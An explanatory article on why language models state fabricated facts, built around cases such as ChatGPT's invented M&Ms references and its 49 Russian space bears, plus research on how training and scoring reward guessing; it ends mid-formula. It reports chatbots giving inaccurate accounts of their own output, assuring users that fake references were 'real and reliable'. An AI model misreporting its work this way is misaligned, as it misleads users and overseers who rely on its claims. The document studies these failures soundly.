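# False facts stated by language models, and whether later versions stop stating them

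## What is a fabricated fact, and how does a language model write one?

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting what is likely to come after the text so far. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, and people ask them about medicine, law, history and cooking. Some of their answers contain fabrications, which are specific names, numbers, events or sources that the model invents and states as fact. The model may describe a person who never lived or a study that nobody ran, in the same even prose it uses for correct answers. One fabrication is the claim that Russia sent dozens of named bears into space. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, still warned users in 2026 on its help page *What is ChatGPT* that the chatbot "will occasionally make up facts".

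### Predicting the next word

Another help page, OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*, explains the principle with the unfinished sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned ___." Early in training, the model's guesses at the blank are largely random. Training slightly adjusts the very large set of numbers that make up the model, called weights, over millions of sentences until "right", "around" and "back" come out as likely. The model predicts tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. OpenAI adds that the weights keep no copies of the training texts, which is slightly oversimplified because models can recite some often-repeated passages word for word. But a model does not store an ordinary fact as an entry that the program looks up.

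At every step, the model gives each token in its vocabulary a score, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. The probability of token *i* is e^(score of *i*) divided by the sum of e^(score) over all tokens. Because e raised to any power is greater than zero, every token has a probability above zero, and the division makes the probabilities add up to exactly 1. The model therefore always has a token it can write next.

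Take the words "The first bear in space was named". No bear has flown in space, so no name is right. The model has to spread its probability over the tokens all the same, and the result might look like this (the figures are invented, and each name counts as one token):

| Next word | Probability | Share if only the top five stay in play |
|---|---|---|
| Misha | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Masha | 0.20 | 0.25 |
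| Boris | 0.10 | 0.125 |
| Yogi | 0.06 | 0.075 |
| Laika | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| everything else together | 0.20 | 0 |

Each name is there for a reason, but none of the reasons involves a bear in a rocket. Misha is a common Russian name for a bear, Yogi is a cartoon bear, and Laika was the dog that the Soviet Union put into orbit in 1957.

The program now has to pick a token. It could always take the likeliest one, but Pantsar and Fabry (2024) point out in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes* that ChatGPT sometimes chooses at random among the likeliest tokens, which makes its text more varied, like human writing. This random choice is called sampling. With the shares in the last column, half of all runs would write "Misha". The chance that two separate runs agree is the sum of the squared shares, 0.50² + 0.25² + 0.125² + 0.075² + 0.05², or about 0.34, so two people who try the same sentence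 would get different names for the bear about two times in three. Turning off the randomness would make every run write "Misha", but it would not make the name more accurate.

A denial is unlikely at this point in the sentence because, when people write "was named", a name nearly always follows. Any continuation that would undo the premise is somewhere in the remaining 0.20 of the probability. A truthful reply has to start earlier, with something like "No bear has", and it appears only if those opening words are likely enough. Once the model has written "Misha", it predicts the next token from text that includes the name, and a launch year and a landing site fit well after it. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) describes models that "snowball" in this way, elaborating on a flawed premise to keep the text coherent. OpenAI acknowledges in its privacy policy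 that the most likely next words are sometimes not the most accurate ones. ConductAtlas' *ChatGPT Factual Accuracy Disclaimer*, a third-party record of the policy's terms, dates this version to March 2026.

### From text predictor to chatbot

Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. According to OpenAI (2023), this text amounts to trillions of words, and one model can occupy a supercomputer for months. The resulting model is good at continuing text but poor at conversation. Given the request "write a story about a princess…", the GPT-4 model at this stage usually continued the sentence, for instance with "about a princess who loves horses", instead of writing a story.

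Post-training turns this model into an assistant that, for example, writes a story when asked for one. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, describe the usual two steps. In the first, the developer trains the model further on pairs of instructions and good responses. In the second, people rank several of the model's responses, and the developer trains another model to predict those rankings. The developer then adjusts the original model so that its responses score well with the second model.

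After post-training, the assistant still writes one token at a time from a list of probabilities, but the probabilities are different. Post-training can make "No bear has" a likely way to begin. It can also make a quick, helpful-sounding name more likely, because much of the training and testing has rewarded guessing over admitting ignorance.

GPT-5 is a model that people can use through a product called ChatGPT. The product combines several models with a chat window, filters, standing instructions that the user does not normally see, and web search, which fetches pages when someone asks a question and gives them to the model to answer from. If ChatGPT gives a false answer in January and a correct one in June, OpenAI may have trained the model further, put a different model behind the same name, added an instruction or let the product search the web. The difference may also be due to chance,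 as with the two bears. A screenshot labeled "ChatGPT" doesn't show which of these happened, or whether the error has gone away.

### The M&Ms references

In January 2023 the economist Gary Smith and the technology consultant Jeffrey Funk published in Salon a verbatim transcript of their exchange with a language model. They labeled the replies GPT-3, the name of an OpenAI model, but also called it a chatbot, so the exact version is uncertain. They had asked for an encyclopedia-style article on the benefits of eating a pound of M&Ms a day. According to the reply, the candy provided vitamins, minerals, fiber and protein, and its antioxidants might lower the risk of cancer, heart disease and diabetes. The reply broke off mid-sentence.

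Smith and Funk then asked for references. Over two replies the chatbot listed six, two of them cut short. One was a 1996 paper by "Casey, C., and Backhouse, J." on the nutritional analysis of plain M&Ms, with volume, issue and page numbers in the *Journal of the American Dietetic Association*. Another, on M&Ms and energy metabolism during exercise, was attributed to a sports nutrition journal. The journals exist, but Smith and Funk say they spent quite a bit of time looking for the papers and found none of them. When they told the chatbot this and asked whether the references were real, it replied that all of them were "real and reliable" and advised searching a scholarly database.

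The chatbot had consulted no database before giving that last reply, although it reads as if it had checked. It produced the assurance in the same way as the references, by writing what was likely to come next in a conversation with a helpful assistant. Asking a model whether its own claim is true produces more text, which may be right or wrong. Smith and Funk concluded more broadly that language models are text generators "devoid of all common sense". One transcript from early 2023 is a very clear example of fabrication, but it is not enough evidence for that conclusion, especially about the models of 2026.

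### What to call it

Such output is usually called "hallucination", but many of the people who study it are unhappy with the word. *AI Hallucinations* (2024), a review of how the literature uses it, found no consistent definition. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) trace the word from work on machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source text, to its use for almost any fluent false statement. Kim and colleagues audited text-based papers with the word in the title from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025, and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors who answered their survey, 23 said that researchers should distinguish such errors from expressions of uncertainty, and 4 said that their own work had. Some use "confabulation" instead, the clinical word for false memories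 that some patients with brain damage report in good faith. The philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater proposed "bullshit" in 2024. Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* traces their usage to an essay by Harry Frankfurt, for whom the bullshitter, unlike the liar, need not say anything false and misrepresents only what he is up to. The three philosophers write in Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* that ChatGPT is bullshitting even when it says true things. On that view, the word cannot distinguish false statements from true ones. Pantsar and Fabry reject all three terms as metaphors from the human mind that do not help anyone understand the mistakes. About 40% of researchers in an earlier study that Kim and colleagues cite chose "fabrication". That word is also flawed, because a person who fabricates evidence means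 to deceive, and Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, stresses that a model has no such intent.

### Where fabrication begins and ends

Huang and colleagues illustrate what they call factual fabrication with an answer, about the Eiffel Tower's environmental effects, that its construction led to the extinction of the "Parisian tiger", an animal of which there is no trace. They distinguish this from factual contradiction, such as a model's claim that Thomas Edison invented the telephone. A checker can refute the Edison claim with an encyclopedia entry on Alexander Graham Bell. For the tiger, the checker can only report that a search found nothing, which was also Smith and Funk's position. The two categories can overlap, however. Liu and colleagues use the example of an answer that gives the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature to Haruki Murakami, when Jon Fosse won it. The author and the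 prize are both real and the award is made up. Under Huang and colleagues' scheme this would be a contradiction, but it is also an invented event stated as fact, and so a fabrication in the sense used here.

A model can give a wrong answer even when it is able to produce the right one. Kim and colleagues asked models each question in 30 paraphrases, under several instructions and with different amounts of randomness. If any version produced the correct answer, they labeled the error a "semantic illusion", meaning that the model could produce the fact but had failed to. If every version produced a confident error, they called it "confabulation". The labels stabilized after about ten paraphrases, although another paraphrase could always produce the correct answer and change a confabulation to a semantic illusion. A single published exchange, such as the one about M&Ms, is not enough to tell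 whether the model could have given the correct answer.

Repeating a common human myth is a different failure. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, wrote 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception, and tested GPT-3 and other models of the time on them. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 answered only that you smash a mirror, while the largest said you would get seven years of bad luck. Lin and colleagues call this an "imitative falsehood". People have written the superstition down many times, so a better predictor of human text is more likely to reproduce it, and the largest models they tested were generally the least truthful. Casey and Backhouse's paper on M&Ms, which nobody had written down, is closer to another example in *TruthfulQA*, where GPT-3 gave 14812 as the answer to 1241 × 123 (it is 152,643). Lin and colleagues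 thought the model had not learned multiplication well enough, and expected larger models to do better.

A model can also misread a document that the user has supplied. Liu and colleagues imagine a news item reporting that a company's revenue fell short of analysts' expectations, and a summary saying that the company beat them. A careful reader can catch the error by comparing the summary with the news item.

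Fiction written on request is not an error. *HAD* (2025), a classification scheme built for software that detects false output, has a category for invented names, concepts and objects and explicitly excludes "artistic or creative fiction". The first reply in the M&Ms transcript is close to this exception. A request for an article on the benefits of eating a pound of candy a day is more or less a request for nonsense, so one could defend the reply as following instructions. That defense doesn't cover the references, because Smith and Funk asked directly whether they were real.

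The error most similar to fabrication is accepting a false premise. A false-premise question assumes something untrue, and people often miss the mistake too. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many say two, although they know that the ark was Noah's. In another of Liu and colleagues' examples, a user places Freedonia, a country from a Marx Brothers film, on the coast above New York and asks for its capital. The model answers "Freedstadt" and adds a population of two million. It accepts the false premise by treating Freedonia as a real place, and it fabricates the capital's name and the population figure. A test for one of these errors can miss the other. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) uses a grading model that gives a response 1 if it challenges the false assumption and 0 if it treats the assumption as true. If the question were whether Freedonia has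 a capital, an answer of only "yes" would get the same 0 as a page of invented history about the country.

How often models still accept a false premise in a question depends on how well it is hidden. *MultiHoax* (2025) says that recent models easily handle the kind of question that misled earlier ones, so it uses questions whose false premise emerges only after several steps of reasoning. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) says that false assumptions are hard to identify and refute even for models trained to do so, but the studies it cites for this are from 2023. The question "How many bears have Russians sent into space?" barely hides its false premise. To answer it with a number, a model has to accept that Russians have sent bears into space and then make up how many.

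## What did models say about Russian bears in space?

The correct answer to "How many bears have Russians sent into space?" is none. The Soviet Union launched dozens of dogs, as well as rabbits, rats and mice. Between November 2022 and roughly the end of 2023, Meta's Galactica, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot each gave people false answers saying that bears had been sent into space.

### Galactica and a bear called Bars

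Meta released a public demo of Galactica, a language model for scientific work, on November 15, 2022. According to MIT Technology Review's report, which the AI Incident Database keeps in French translation, Meta trained it on 48 million papers, textbooks, lecture notes, websites and encyclopedias, and advertised that it could write encyclopedia articles. Within hours, scientists were sharing its mistakes.

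Al-Sibai reports in *Facebook Takes Down AI That Churns Out Fake Academic Papers* that when a user asked Galactica for a Wikipedia article on "bears in space", it wrote about a Soviet bear named Bars who flew aboard Sputnik 2. The account is third-hand, because Al-Sibai gives a one-sentence summary of an article from a Y Combinator forum thread that the AI researcher David Chapman had linked to. JPxG, Cuerden and colleagues add in *Galactic dreams, encyclopedic reality* that Galactica tended to support such articles with fake citations, sometimes attributed to real scientists in the field.

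Galactica's mix of true and false details is better documented in two articles that Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, saved on the day of the release and checked. When he asked about the experiment to determine the gravitational constant, he got an article about a NASA satellite that tested general relativity (Davis 2022, *Experiment with GALACTICA*). The satellite and Leonard Schiff, the physicist who proposed it, were both real. But according to the article, Schiff received his doctorate in 1962 and then became a professor at the University of Maryland. He received his doctorate from MIT in 1937 and never taught at Maryland. The second article credited the Greek astronomer Aristarchus with observing Venus cross the sun in 362 BC, about half a century before he was born.

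Meta took the demonstration offline on November 17. A year later Joelle Pineau, Meta's vice president of AI research, said in VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023) that Galactica had been a research project but people had expected a product, and that Meta withdrew it so that nobody would be misled into using it. She also said that its scientific training text made it hallucinate less than other models, but the article gives no figures to support this. Meta did not correct the model's false claims about bears. The Conversation's *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge* noted that the code stayed available. Anyone who ran the model could presumably still get the same kind of article.

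### ChatGPT's 49 bears, and 5, and 52

Gary Smith, who co-wrote the M&Ms transcript, asked ChatGPT how many bears Russians had sent into space. OpenAI had released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and Smith published the exchange in February 2023 in the Mind Matters article *Let’s Take the “I” Out of AI*. ChatGPT answered that Russia had sent an estimated 49 bears since 1957. When Smith asked for their names, it gave seven: Alyosha, Ugolek, Zvezdochka, Strelka, Belka, Pushinka and Vladimir. When he asked for references, it gave a link to a National Geographic article that does not exist.

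When Smith asked for more, ChatGPT gave him links to two pages that don't exist. One was supposedly a CNET article about bears that had saved astronauts' lives, and the other was supposedly a New York Times report from November 1992 about two bears that had been orbiting the Earth for 15 years.

Smith writes in Mind Matters' *Internet Pollution* that in later exchanges ChatGPT gave the number of bears as 5, 52, or something else, again with made-up names and references. The random choice of tokens would produce this kind of variation if the model had no firm number to begin with. Smith did not print these other exchanges, and he did not say how often he had asked or whether ChatGPT ever replied that there were no bears. His reports show that the error happened more than once, but an error rate can't be calculated from them.

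Smith is also a declared critic who calls himself skeptical in the first of these articles. He is a senior fellow of the Walter Bradley Center, which publishes Mind Matters and asks readers for donations "in light of the enduring truth of human exceptionalism". The center belongs to the Discovery Institute, a think tank best known for promoting intelligent design. A critic has a motive to publish only his funniest transcripts. However, ChatGPT also produced claims about bears in space for two other people that spring, neither of whom was writing for the center.

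### Marfusha, twice

One of them wrote for The Signpost, a newspaper about Wikipedia produced by its volunteer editors. In its *Technology report* of March 9, 2023, the writer gave ChatGPT a series of prompts, including several that had drawn embarrassing answers from Galactica. One was "Generate an article on spacefaring Soviet bears".

ChatGPT wrote a full article in which Dr. Vladimir Yazdovsky, the Soviet Air Force's chief physician, chooses bears because they tolerate cold and seldom get motion sickness. In the article, the first bear, Marfusha, flies in 1960 on an R-2A rocket from the Kapustin Yar missile range, in a capsule with a porthole for her to look out of. In 1966 two more bears, Mishka and Masha, spend a day in orbit, longer than any animal before them, and survive a parachute failure. The Signpost called the article "kinda adorable, and harmless" and marked it as failed.

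The other was Sissel McCarthy, who directs the journalism program at Hunter College in New York. She asked ChatGPT to "write a paragraph about the first bear to travel in space" and had her students check the result. In an April 2023 article for News Literacy Matters, she writes that ChatGPT's bear was again Marfusha. Hunter ACERT (2023), the college's teaching center, reports that the students found mainly incorrect facts, mixed with statements about other animals that had gone to space, and that every citation was fake.

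McCarthy told ChatGPT that its links seemed to be fabricated. ChatGPT apologized and added, "I do not have the ability to fabricate information", according to ACERT's *ChatGPT Fabricated Links* (2023). It then offered three new sources, which were also fabricated. The first was a National Geographic article called "The First Bear in Space: A Cold War Mystery". The second was a NASA page on Korabl-Sputnik 2, a real Soviet spacecraft that carried dogs in 1960, but the catalog number in the link was for a 1961 launch. The third was a Smithsonian page on Soviet space dogs, although the paragraph it was meant to support was about a bear.

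McCarthy, Smith and the Signpost did not record which version of ChatGPT they used, so they may not all have used the same model.

### Copilot repeats the number

Around the end of 2023, Smith asked Microsoft Copilot his question. Copilot, the successor to Bing's chatbot, used OpenAI's newer GPT-4 model and web search. He thought OpenAI's trainers might have fixed the answer by then. Copilot replied that Russia had sent about 49 bears into space since 1957, called them brave, and listed the same seven names in the same order.

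It cited four web pages. Three discussed ChatGPT's false claims about bears in space, and the fourth was a history of Russian space dogs.

Copilot very probably copied this answer. Seven names can be arranged in 5,040 orders, though a model isn't equally likely to produce each one, and even ChatGPT had not given the number 49 every time. Its source is less clear. Two of the pages Copilot cited were by Smith or quoted him, but according to Mind Matters neither link led to his article with the 49 bears. Copilot may have fetched that article without citing it, or found another page that reprinted the exchange. The exchange may also have been in GPT-4's training text.

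Smith says that no web page mentioned 49 Russian space bears, or bears with those names, when ChatGPT first came up with them. ChatGPT's training text at the time ended in 2021, so it could not have picked up the idea from Galactica either. A year later, there was text about the 49 bears. If Copilot did copy its answer, it was repeating an existing falsehood rather than inventing one, as when a model says that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. Smith expects this to happen with many other errors, as models fill the web with false claims and later models learn from them.

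### The bears against the historical record

Most of the details in these answers belong to real people, places and animals.

| What the model wrote | What is known | Kind of detail |
|---|---|---|
| Bars, a bear aboard Sputnik 2 | Bars was a dog who died when a rocket exploded on July 28, 1960. Sputnik 2 carried the dog Laika in November 1957. | Moved from two dogs |
| Belka and Strelka | Two dogs who spent about a day in orbit in August 1960 and returned alive | Moved |
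| Zvezdochka | A dog who made one orbit in March 1961 | Moved |
| Ugolek | A dog, also spelled Ugolyok, who spent 22 days in orbit in 1966 with another dog, Veterok | Moved |
| Pushinka | One of Strelka's puppies, a Soviet gift to the Kennedy family, who never flew | Moved, with an invented flight |
| Alyosha and Vladimir | Common men's names; no known Soviet space animal had either | Apparently invented |
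| 49 bears since 1957 | No bears; 1957 is the year of Laika's flight | Invented number |
| Marfusha, the first bear in space, in 1960 | A rabbit who flew on July 2, 1959 | Moved, with the wrong year |
| An R-2A rocket from Kapustin Yar | A real rocket and a real range, which the Soviet Union used for short animal flights | Real |
| Dr. Vladimir Yazdovsky | A real physician who prepared Laika, Belka and Strelka for their flights | Real person, invented plan |
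| Mishka and Masha, a day in orbit in 1966 | A dog named Mishka made short flights in 1951. No space animal named Masha is known. The real pair of 1966 was Veterok and Ugolyok. | Moved and invented |
| Articles in National Geographic, CNET and The New York Times | Real publications, no such articles | Invented |

The three sets of answers contain eleven named bears. Seven of the names belonged to dogs, one to a rabbit, and three to no known space animal. Mishka is a doubtful case because it is a form of Misha, the usual name for a bear, which may be where the model got it.

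Of the bears, Marfusha takes the most details from a real animal, a rabbit of that name that flew on an R-2A rocket from Kapustin Yar. ChatGPT gave the right rocket and launch site, but it was a year off and called her a bear. The claim that Mishka and Masha set a record in 1966 by spending a day in orbit is wrong about more than the species, because the dogs Belka and Strelka had already spent a day in orbit in 1960.

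Some smaller details also have real counterparts. Dezik, one of the first two dogs in space, died later in 1951 when a parachute failed to open. Soviet scientists preferred stray dogs because they expected strays to cope with the stresses of spaceflight, and the article for the Signpost includes a similar reason for choosing bears. These similarities may be coincidences, since parachutes and hardy animals would appear in almost any story about animals in rockets.

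One US program of the same period did use real bears. In March 1962 the US Air Force ejected a black bear named Yogi in an escape capsule from a B-58 bomber flying faster than sound. She parachuted down and survived. The aircraft was at about 35,000 feet, or 11 kilometers, while space begins at 100 kilometers by the most common convention. Nothing in the published answers resembles this test, so there is no sign that the models confused it with a Soviet spaceflight.

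### How the dogs may have become bears

Nobody examined these models' internals while they were writing the answers, so any account of how the mixture arose is a hypothesis. The simplest one is based on next-token prediction. Except for the word "bears", the phrase "the bears sent into space by Russia" resembles text that people have written many times about Soviet animals in rockets. When the model reaches the place where names should come, it has no names of space bears from its training, but Belka and Strelka have followed very similar words in thousands of documents.

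This would explain why so many of the names are dogs' names, and why Marfusha appeared for both McCarthy and the Signpost. If ChatGPT had been choosing among all Russian names, two people would be unlikely to get the same rabbit's name. The Signpost's writer also asked ChatGPT for the plot of *Broken Hearts*, a little-known tragedy by W. S. Gilbert, who is famous for the comic operas he wrote with Arthur Sullivan. ChatGPT described it as a comic opera with character names from *The Sorcerer*, *Patience* and *The Yeomen of the Guard*, all by Gilbert and Sullivan. Here too the model seems to have had little text about the subject it was asked about and a lot about related ones.

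The hypothesis explains the numbers less well. According to EPFL Graph Search, a Swiss university's reference site, Soviet missions of the 1950s and 1960s had places for at least 57 dogs. The answers 49 and 52 are fairly close to that, but this may be a coincidence rather than a sign that the count of dogs became a count of bears. ChatGPT also answered 5, and among several different numbers, one or two are likely to be close to some real figure by chance.

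Fiction is another possible source. *Russian and polar bears unite* (Beyer, 2015) used pictures from B. Mikhailov's Soviet book *How the Bear Flew into Space*, which Beyer dates to 1973 (the blog The Charnel-House gives 1970). Text about such books could make models slightly more likely to mention a bear in a rocket. Still, nobody has traced a name or date from the models' answers back to such a story, whereas the dogs and the rabbit are easy to trace.

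### Why bears, when ChatGPT rejected Nixon's invasion of Canada?

ChatGPT rejected some of the false premises in the Signpost's test. It replied that there was no factual basis for saying Richard Nixon had decided to invade Canada. Four months earlier, JPxG and colleagues had used the same example to explain how language models work, writing that a model given the start of a sentence about Nixon's reasons would complete it with reasons. ChatGPT also said that eating crushed glass had no known benefits, and it refused to write an article promoting it when the writer reworded the request. Galactica had produced papers claiming that crushed glass improved the growth of pigs.

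The Signpost suggests that ChatGPT seemed to have instructions to filter out harmful information but no such checks "for mere fun". This explanation fits the glass example well, since a person could get hurt, and also *Broken Hearts*, where a false plot harms nobody. It fits the Nixon example less well, unless any false claim about a president counts as harmful.

ChatGPT's answer about Atlantis is a bigger problem for the explanation based on harmlessness. In the same test, the writer asked about the destruction of Atlantis, apparently as an event that had affected Greek history. ChatGPT replied that Atlantis was a myth from Plato, though this false premise was about as harmless as the one about bears in space.

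What people have written about each subject may explain more. Many texts say that Atlantis is a legend and that swallowing glass is dangerous. Before 2022 hardly anyone had a reason to write that the Soviet Union never sent bears into space, so a model's training data would have contained few such denials. The claim about bears is also close to something true, because the Soviet Union did send animals into space, while nothing similar is true of Nixon and Canada. Both explanations could be partly right. The Signpost printed only one reply to each prompt, and another run of the bear prompt might have produced a denial.

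### Has anyone asked again?

Smith predicted in *Internet Pollution* that human trainers would eventually teach Copilot and other chatbots to answer that no bears had gone into space, but would miss thousands of other errors. He may well have been right about the bears, but neither he nor anyone else seems to have published a later chatbot answer to his question. Mind Matters repeated the story in *Astrophysicist* (2024), in connection with the physicist Adam Frank's objections to the word "hallucination", and in *Insights into why chatbots hallucinate, spewing false information* (2025), but neither article includes a new test.

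A correct answer from a current chatbot would be hard to interpret. A useful re-test would need to record the exact model, turn web search off, and repeat the question many times in different words. Even then, newer models have probably been trained on articles about the bears, which have become a standard example of a chatbot's mistake since Smith's test in early 2023. A model could have learned from those articles that this story is false and still invent names for an animal that nobody has written about. Checking for that would require asking about a different animal.

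## Why does training lead models to guess instead of saying they do not know?

When Gary Smith asked how many bears Russians had sent into space, ChatGPT could have replied that it did not know. Models also guess at ordinary questions. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, an OpenAI researcher and the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave July 3, June 15 and January 1, but Kalai was born in autumn. When they asked three models for the title of his doctoral dissertation, each gave a different title from a different year, and all were wrong.

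Their explanation has two parts. Pretraining leads a model to write some false statements even if every sentence in its training text is true, and the tests that developers use to compare models then reward guessing. The pretraining part extends a result from Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023).

### From writing statements to judging them

A model that never makes a false statement is easy to build, since it could answer every question with "I don't know" or only copy passages from an accurate training text. But pretraining rewards a model for matching the whole range of text that people write, and neither of these models does that. Kalai and colleagues therefore had to show that a model that matches the text well will also make errors.

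They did this by comparing writing with a quiz, which they call Is-It-Valid. Half of the items in the quiz are true statements from the training text, and the other half are false statements picked at random from all the plausible ones. Any language model can take the quiz, because it gives every statement a probability. If there are E plausible false statements, a probability above 1/E counts as the answer "valid", and anything else counts as "error". Kalai and colleagues prove that

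share of false statements in the model's writing ≥ 2 × (share of quiz items it gets wrong) − V/E − δ

where V is the number of valid statements and δ (delta) measures how badly calibrated the model is. More exactly, δ is the difference between how often statements above the 1/E threshold appear in the model's writing and how often they appear in the training text.

The proof covers two ways a model can get a quiz item wrong. The first is to give a false statement a probability above 1/E. Each such statement makes up only 1/(2E) of the quiz, but the model writes it with a probability of more than 1/E, so the error is at least twice as common in its writing as in the quiz. The second is to give a true statement a probability of 1/E or less. A well-calibrated model writes statements from this low range about as often as they appear in the training text. There are only V true statements, so the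 ones in the low range can make up at most V/E of what the model writes, and the rest of what it writes from that range must be false.

If a person's birthday appears nowhere in the training text, a model might give each of the 365 days of the year a probability of 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364, and every date falls just below it. The model then rejects every date in the quiz, including the right one, and gets exactly half of the items wrong. Its δ is zero, so the lower bound is 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or about 99.7%. If the model has to name a date, it will be wrong 364 times out of 365, which is also about 99.7%.

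### Why calibration matters

A weather forecaster is calibrated if, for example, it rains on 30% of the days for which they give a 30% chance of rain. The bound uses a weaker condition, because it compares the model with the training text at only one threshold.

A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, and it shows why the condition matters. If the training text always gives a date, this model always answers in a way the text never does, so its δ is 1 and the lower bound falls below zero. The theorem therefore allows a model to avoid errors, but only if it abstains far more often than its training text does.

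Kalai and colleagues expect δ to be small after pretraining. If a model gives too little total probability to the statements above the threshold, multiplying their probabilities by the same factor would improve its predictions, so further training should make that change. When no such change helps, δ is zero.

OpenAI's plots of GPT-4's answers to multiple-choice questions provide some evidence for this assumption. The model's probabilities matched its accuracy well after pretraining, but less well after reinforcement learning, a type of post-training that rewards good responses. However, Kalai and Vempala note that calibration on a multiple-choice test differs from calibration over everything a model might write, so the plots support the assumption only indirectly.

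### The singleton rate and a million birthdays

To estimate how often a model will lack a fact it needs, Kalai and Vempala used a statistical method that goes back to Alan Turing. The method uses the share of observations whose kind has appeared only once to estimate the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind. For example, if a birdwatcher lists 100 birds and 20 of them are the only one of their species on the list, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%.

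The singleton rate applies this method to training text. It is the number of questions that the text answers exactly once, divided by the total number of training examples. Suppose the text contains one million statements of people's birthdays. Of these, 800,000 are about 20,000 well-known people, with 40 statements for each. The other 200,000 are about people whose birthday appears only once. The singleton rate is 200,000 divided by 1,000,000, or 20%.

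If users then ask about people in the same proportions as the text mentions them, about 20% of the questions will involve someone whose birthday the text never gives. A calibrated model answers these questions as often as the text would have, and nearly all of those answers are wrong, so its overall error rate is about 20%.

This figure is a share of statements, not of people. More than 90% of the people in the example appear only once. The errors also need not be about those people. Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated model that comes very close to the lower bound, yet it has memorized every birthday in the training text and makes errors only about people missing from that text.

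The full theorem subtracts several corrections from the singleton rate. With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where W is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question (364 for birthdays), N is the number of training examples and ln is the natural logarithm. With one million examples, a singleton rate of 20% and a δ of zero, the guaranteed minimum is only about 7.7%. With 100 million examples it is about 18%. With 1,000 examples the corrections are larger than the singleton rate, and the theorem guarantees nothing.

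### What the theorem assumes

The theorem assumes that the training text contains no false statements, that each fact can be worded in only one way, and that users' questions follow the same distribution as those in training. None of these assumptions holds for a real chatbot. Kalai and colleagues argue that real conditions should produce more errors, so a lower bound on errors in the ideal case is still informative.

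Their assumption that the answers have no pattern is more restrictive. Nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other facts, but many facts are easier to predict. Kalai and Vempala give the example of what somebody had for lunch, where and when. If a person eats the same sandwich in the same place every day, a model can learn the habit and make fewer errors. Their version of the assumption, regularity, is that after training no unseen statement is much more likely than the others.

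*Innovation* (2026) points out a weakness in one of Kalai and Vempala's bounds. If one assumes only that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, the correction grows with the size of the training text until the bound becomes meaningless. Kalai and Vempala knew this, and they avoid it by also assuming that the unseen statements are equally likely to come up. Real facts may not be that regular. In the 2025 theorem, the correct answers are random by definition, and the correction for the size of the training text shrinks as the text grows.

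The singleton rate also can't explain every fabrication. Kalai and Vempala point out that even an uncited scientific paper usually appears on its authors' web pages and in several indexes, so most titles should occur more than once in the training text. They see no statistical reason why a model must invent references, and suggest that it may not have enough capacity to store them all. Even a perfect memory would not have helped with the references on M&Ms, because papers showing that a pound of candy a day is healthy probably did not exist.

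Other errors come from how a model processes text. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. A model receives the word as a few tokens, such as D, EEP, SEE and K, which makes counting letters difficult. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, spelled out the word and correctly counted one D.

### Rare facts in real models

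Real models don't memorize everything they read once. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) searched the web text that developers use for pretraining. For each question, they counted the documents that mentioned the same people, places or things as the question and its answer. For a question about Laika's spacecraft, these would be the documents that mention both Laika and Sputnik 2. A model's ability to answer a question depended on the number of such documents.

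Larger models did better on rare facts, but Kandpal and colleagues estimated that the models of the time would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on questions with few relevant documents. Giving the model relevant documents along with the question made it rely less on what it had learned in pretraining. *CoLoTa* (2025), which reviews this research, describes the relationship between the number of relevant documents and accuracy as both correlational and causal, and reports that two other teams, using different sets of questions, also found models worse at memorizing rare facts.

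The document counts are approximate, since a document can mention Laika and Sputnik 2 without saying that one flew in the other. Accuracy also falls equally whether a model invents an answer or says that it doesn't know. The study is therefore better evidence of which facts models lack than of how often they invent answers. Still, its findings fit ChatGPT's partly correct account of Marfusha, a little-known rabbit.

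Post-training can increase hallucinations if it includes facts that the model did not learn in pretraining. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) studied the effect of fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. According to Kalai and colleagues' summary of the results, fine-tuning on new information can reduce hallucinations at first, but they increase later.

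One possible explanation is that example answers written by people teach a model to guess, as well as teaching it facts. A person writing an example answer about an obscure poet may have looked up the poet's birthday. If the model has not already learned that date, the example trains it to give a precise date without a basis for one, and it may do the same for other poets.

### How scoring rewards a guess

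Developers could use post-training to make a model abstain more often. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this, because they give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with a 50% chance of being right earns 0.5 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Even a random guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, so a model gets the highest expected score by never abstaining.

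They propose telling the model how confident it should be before it answers, and subtracting points for errors. If the threshold is t, a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, a correct answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. A guess that has a probability p of being right then earns, on average,

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

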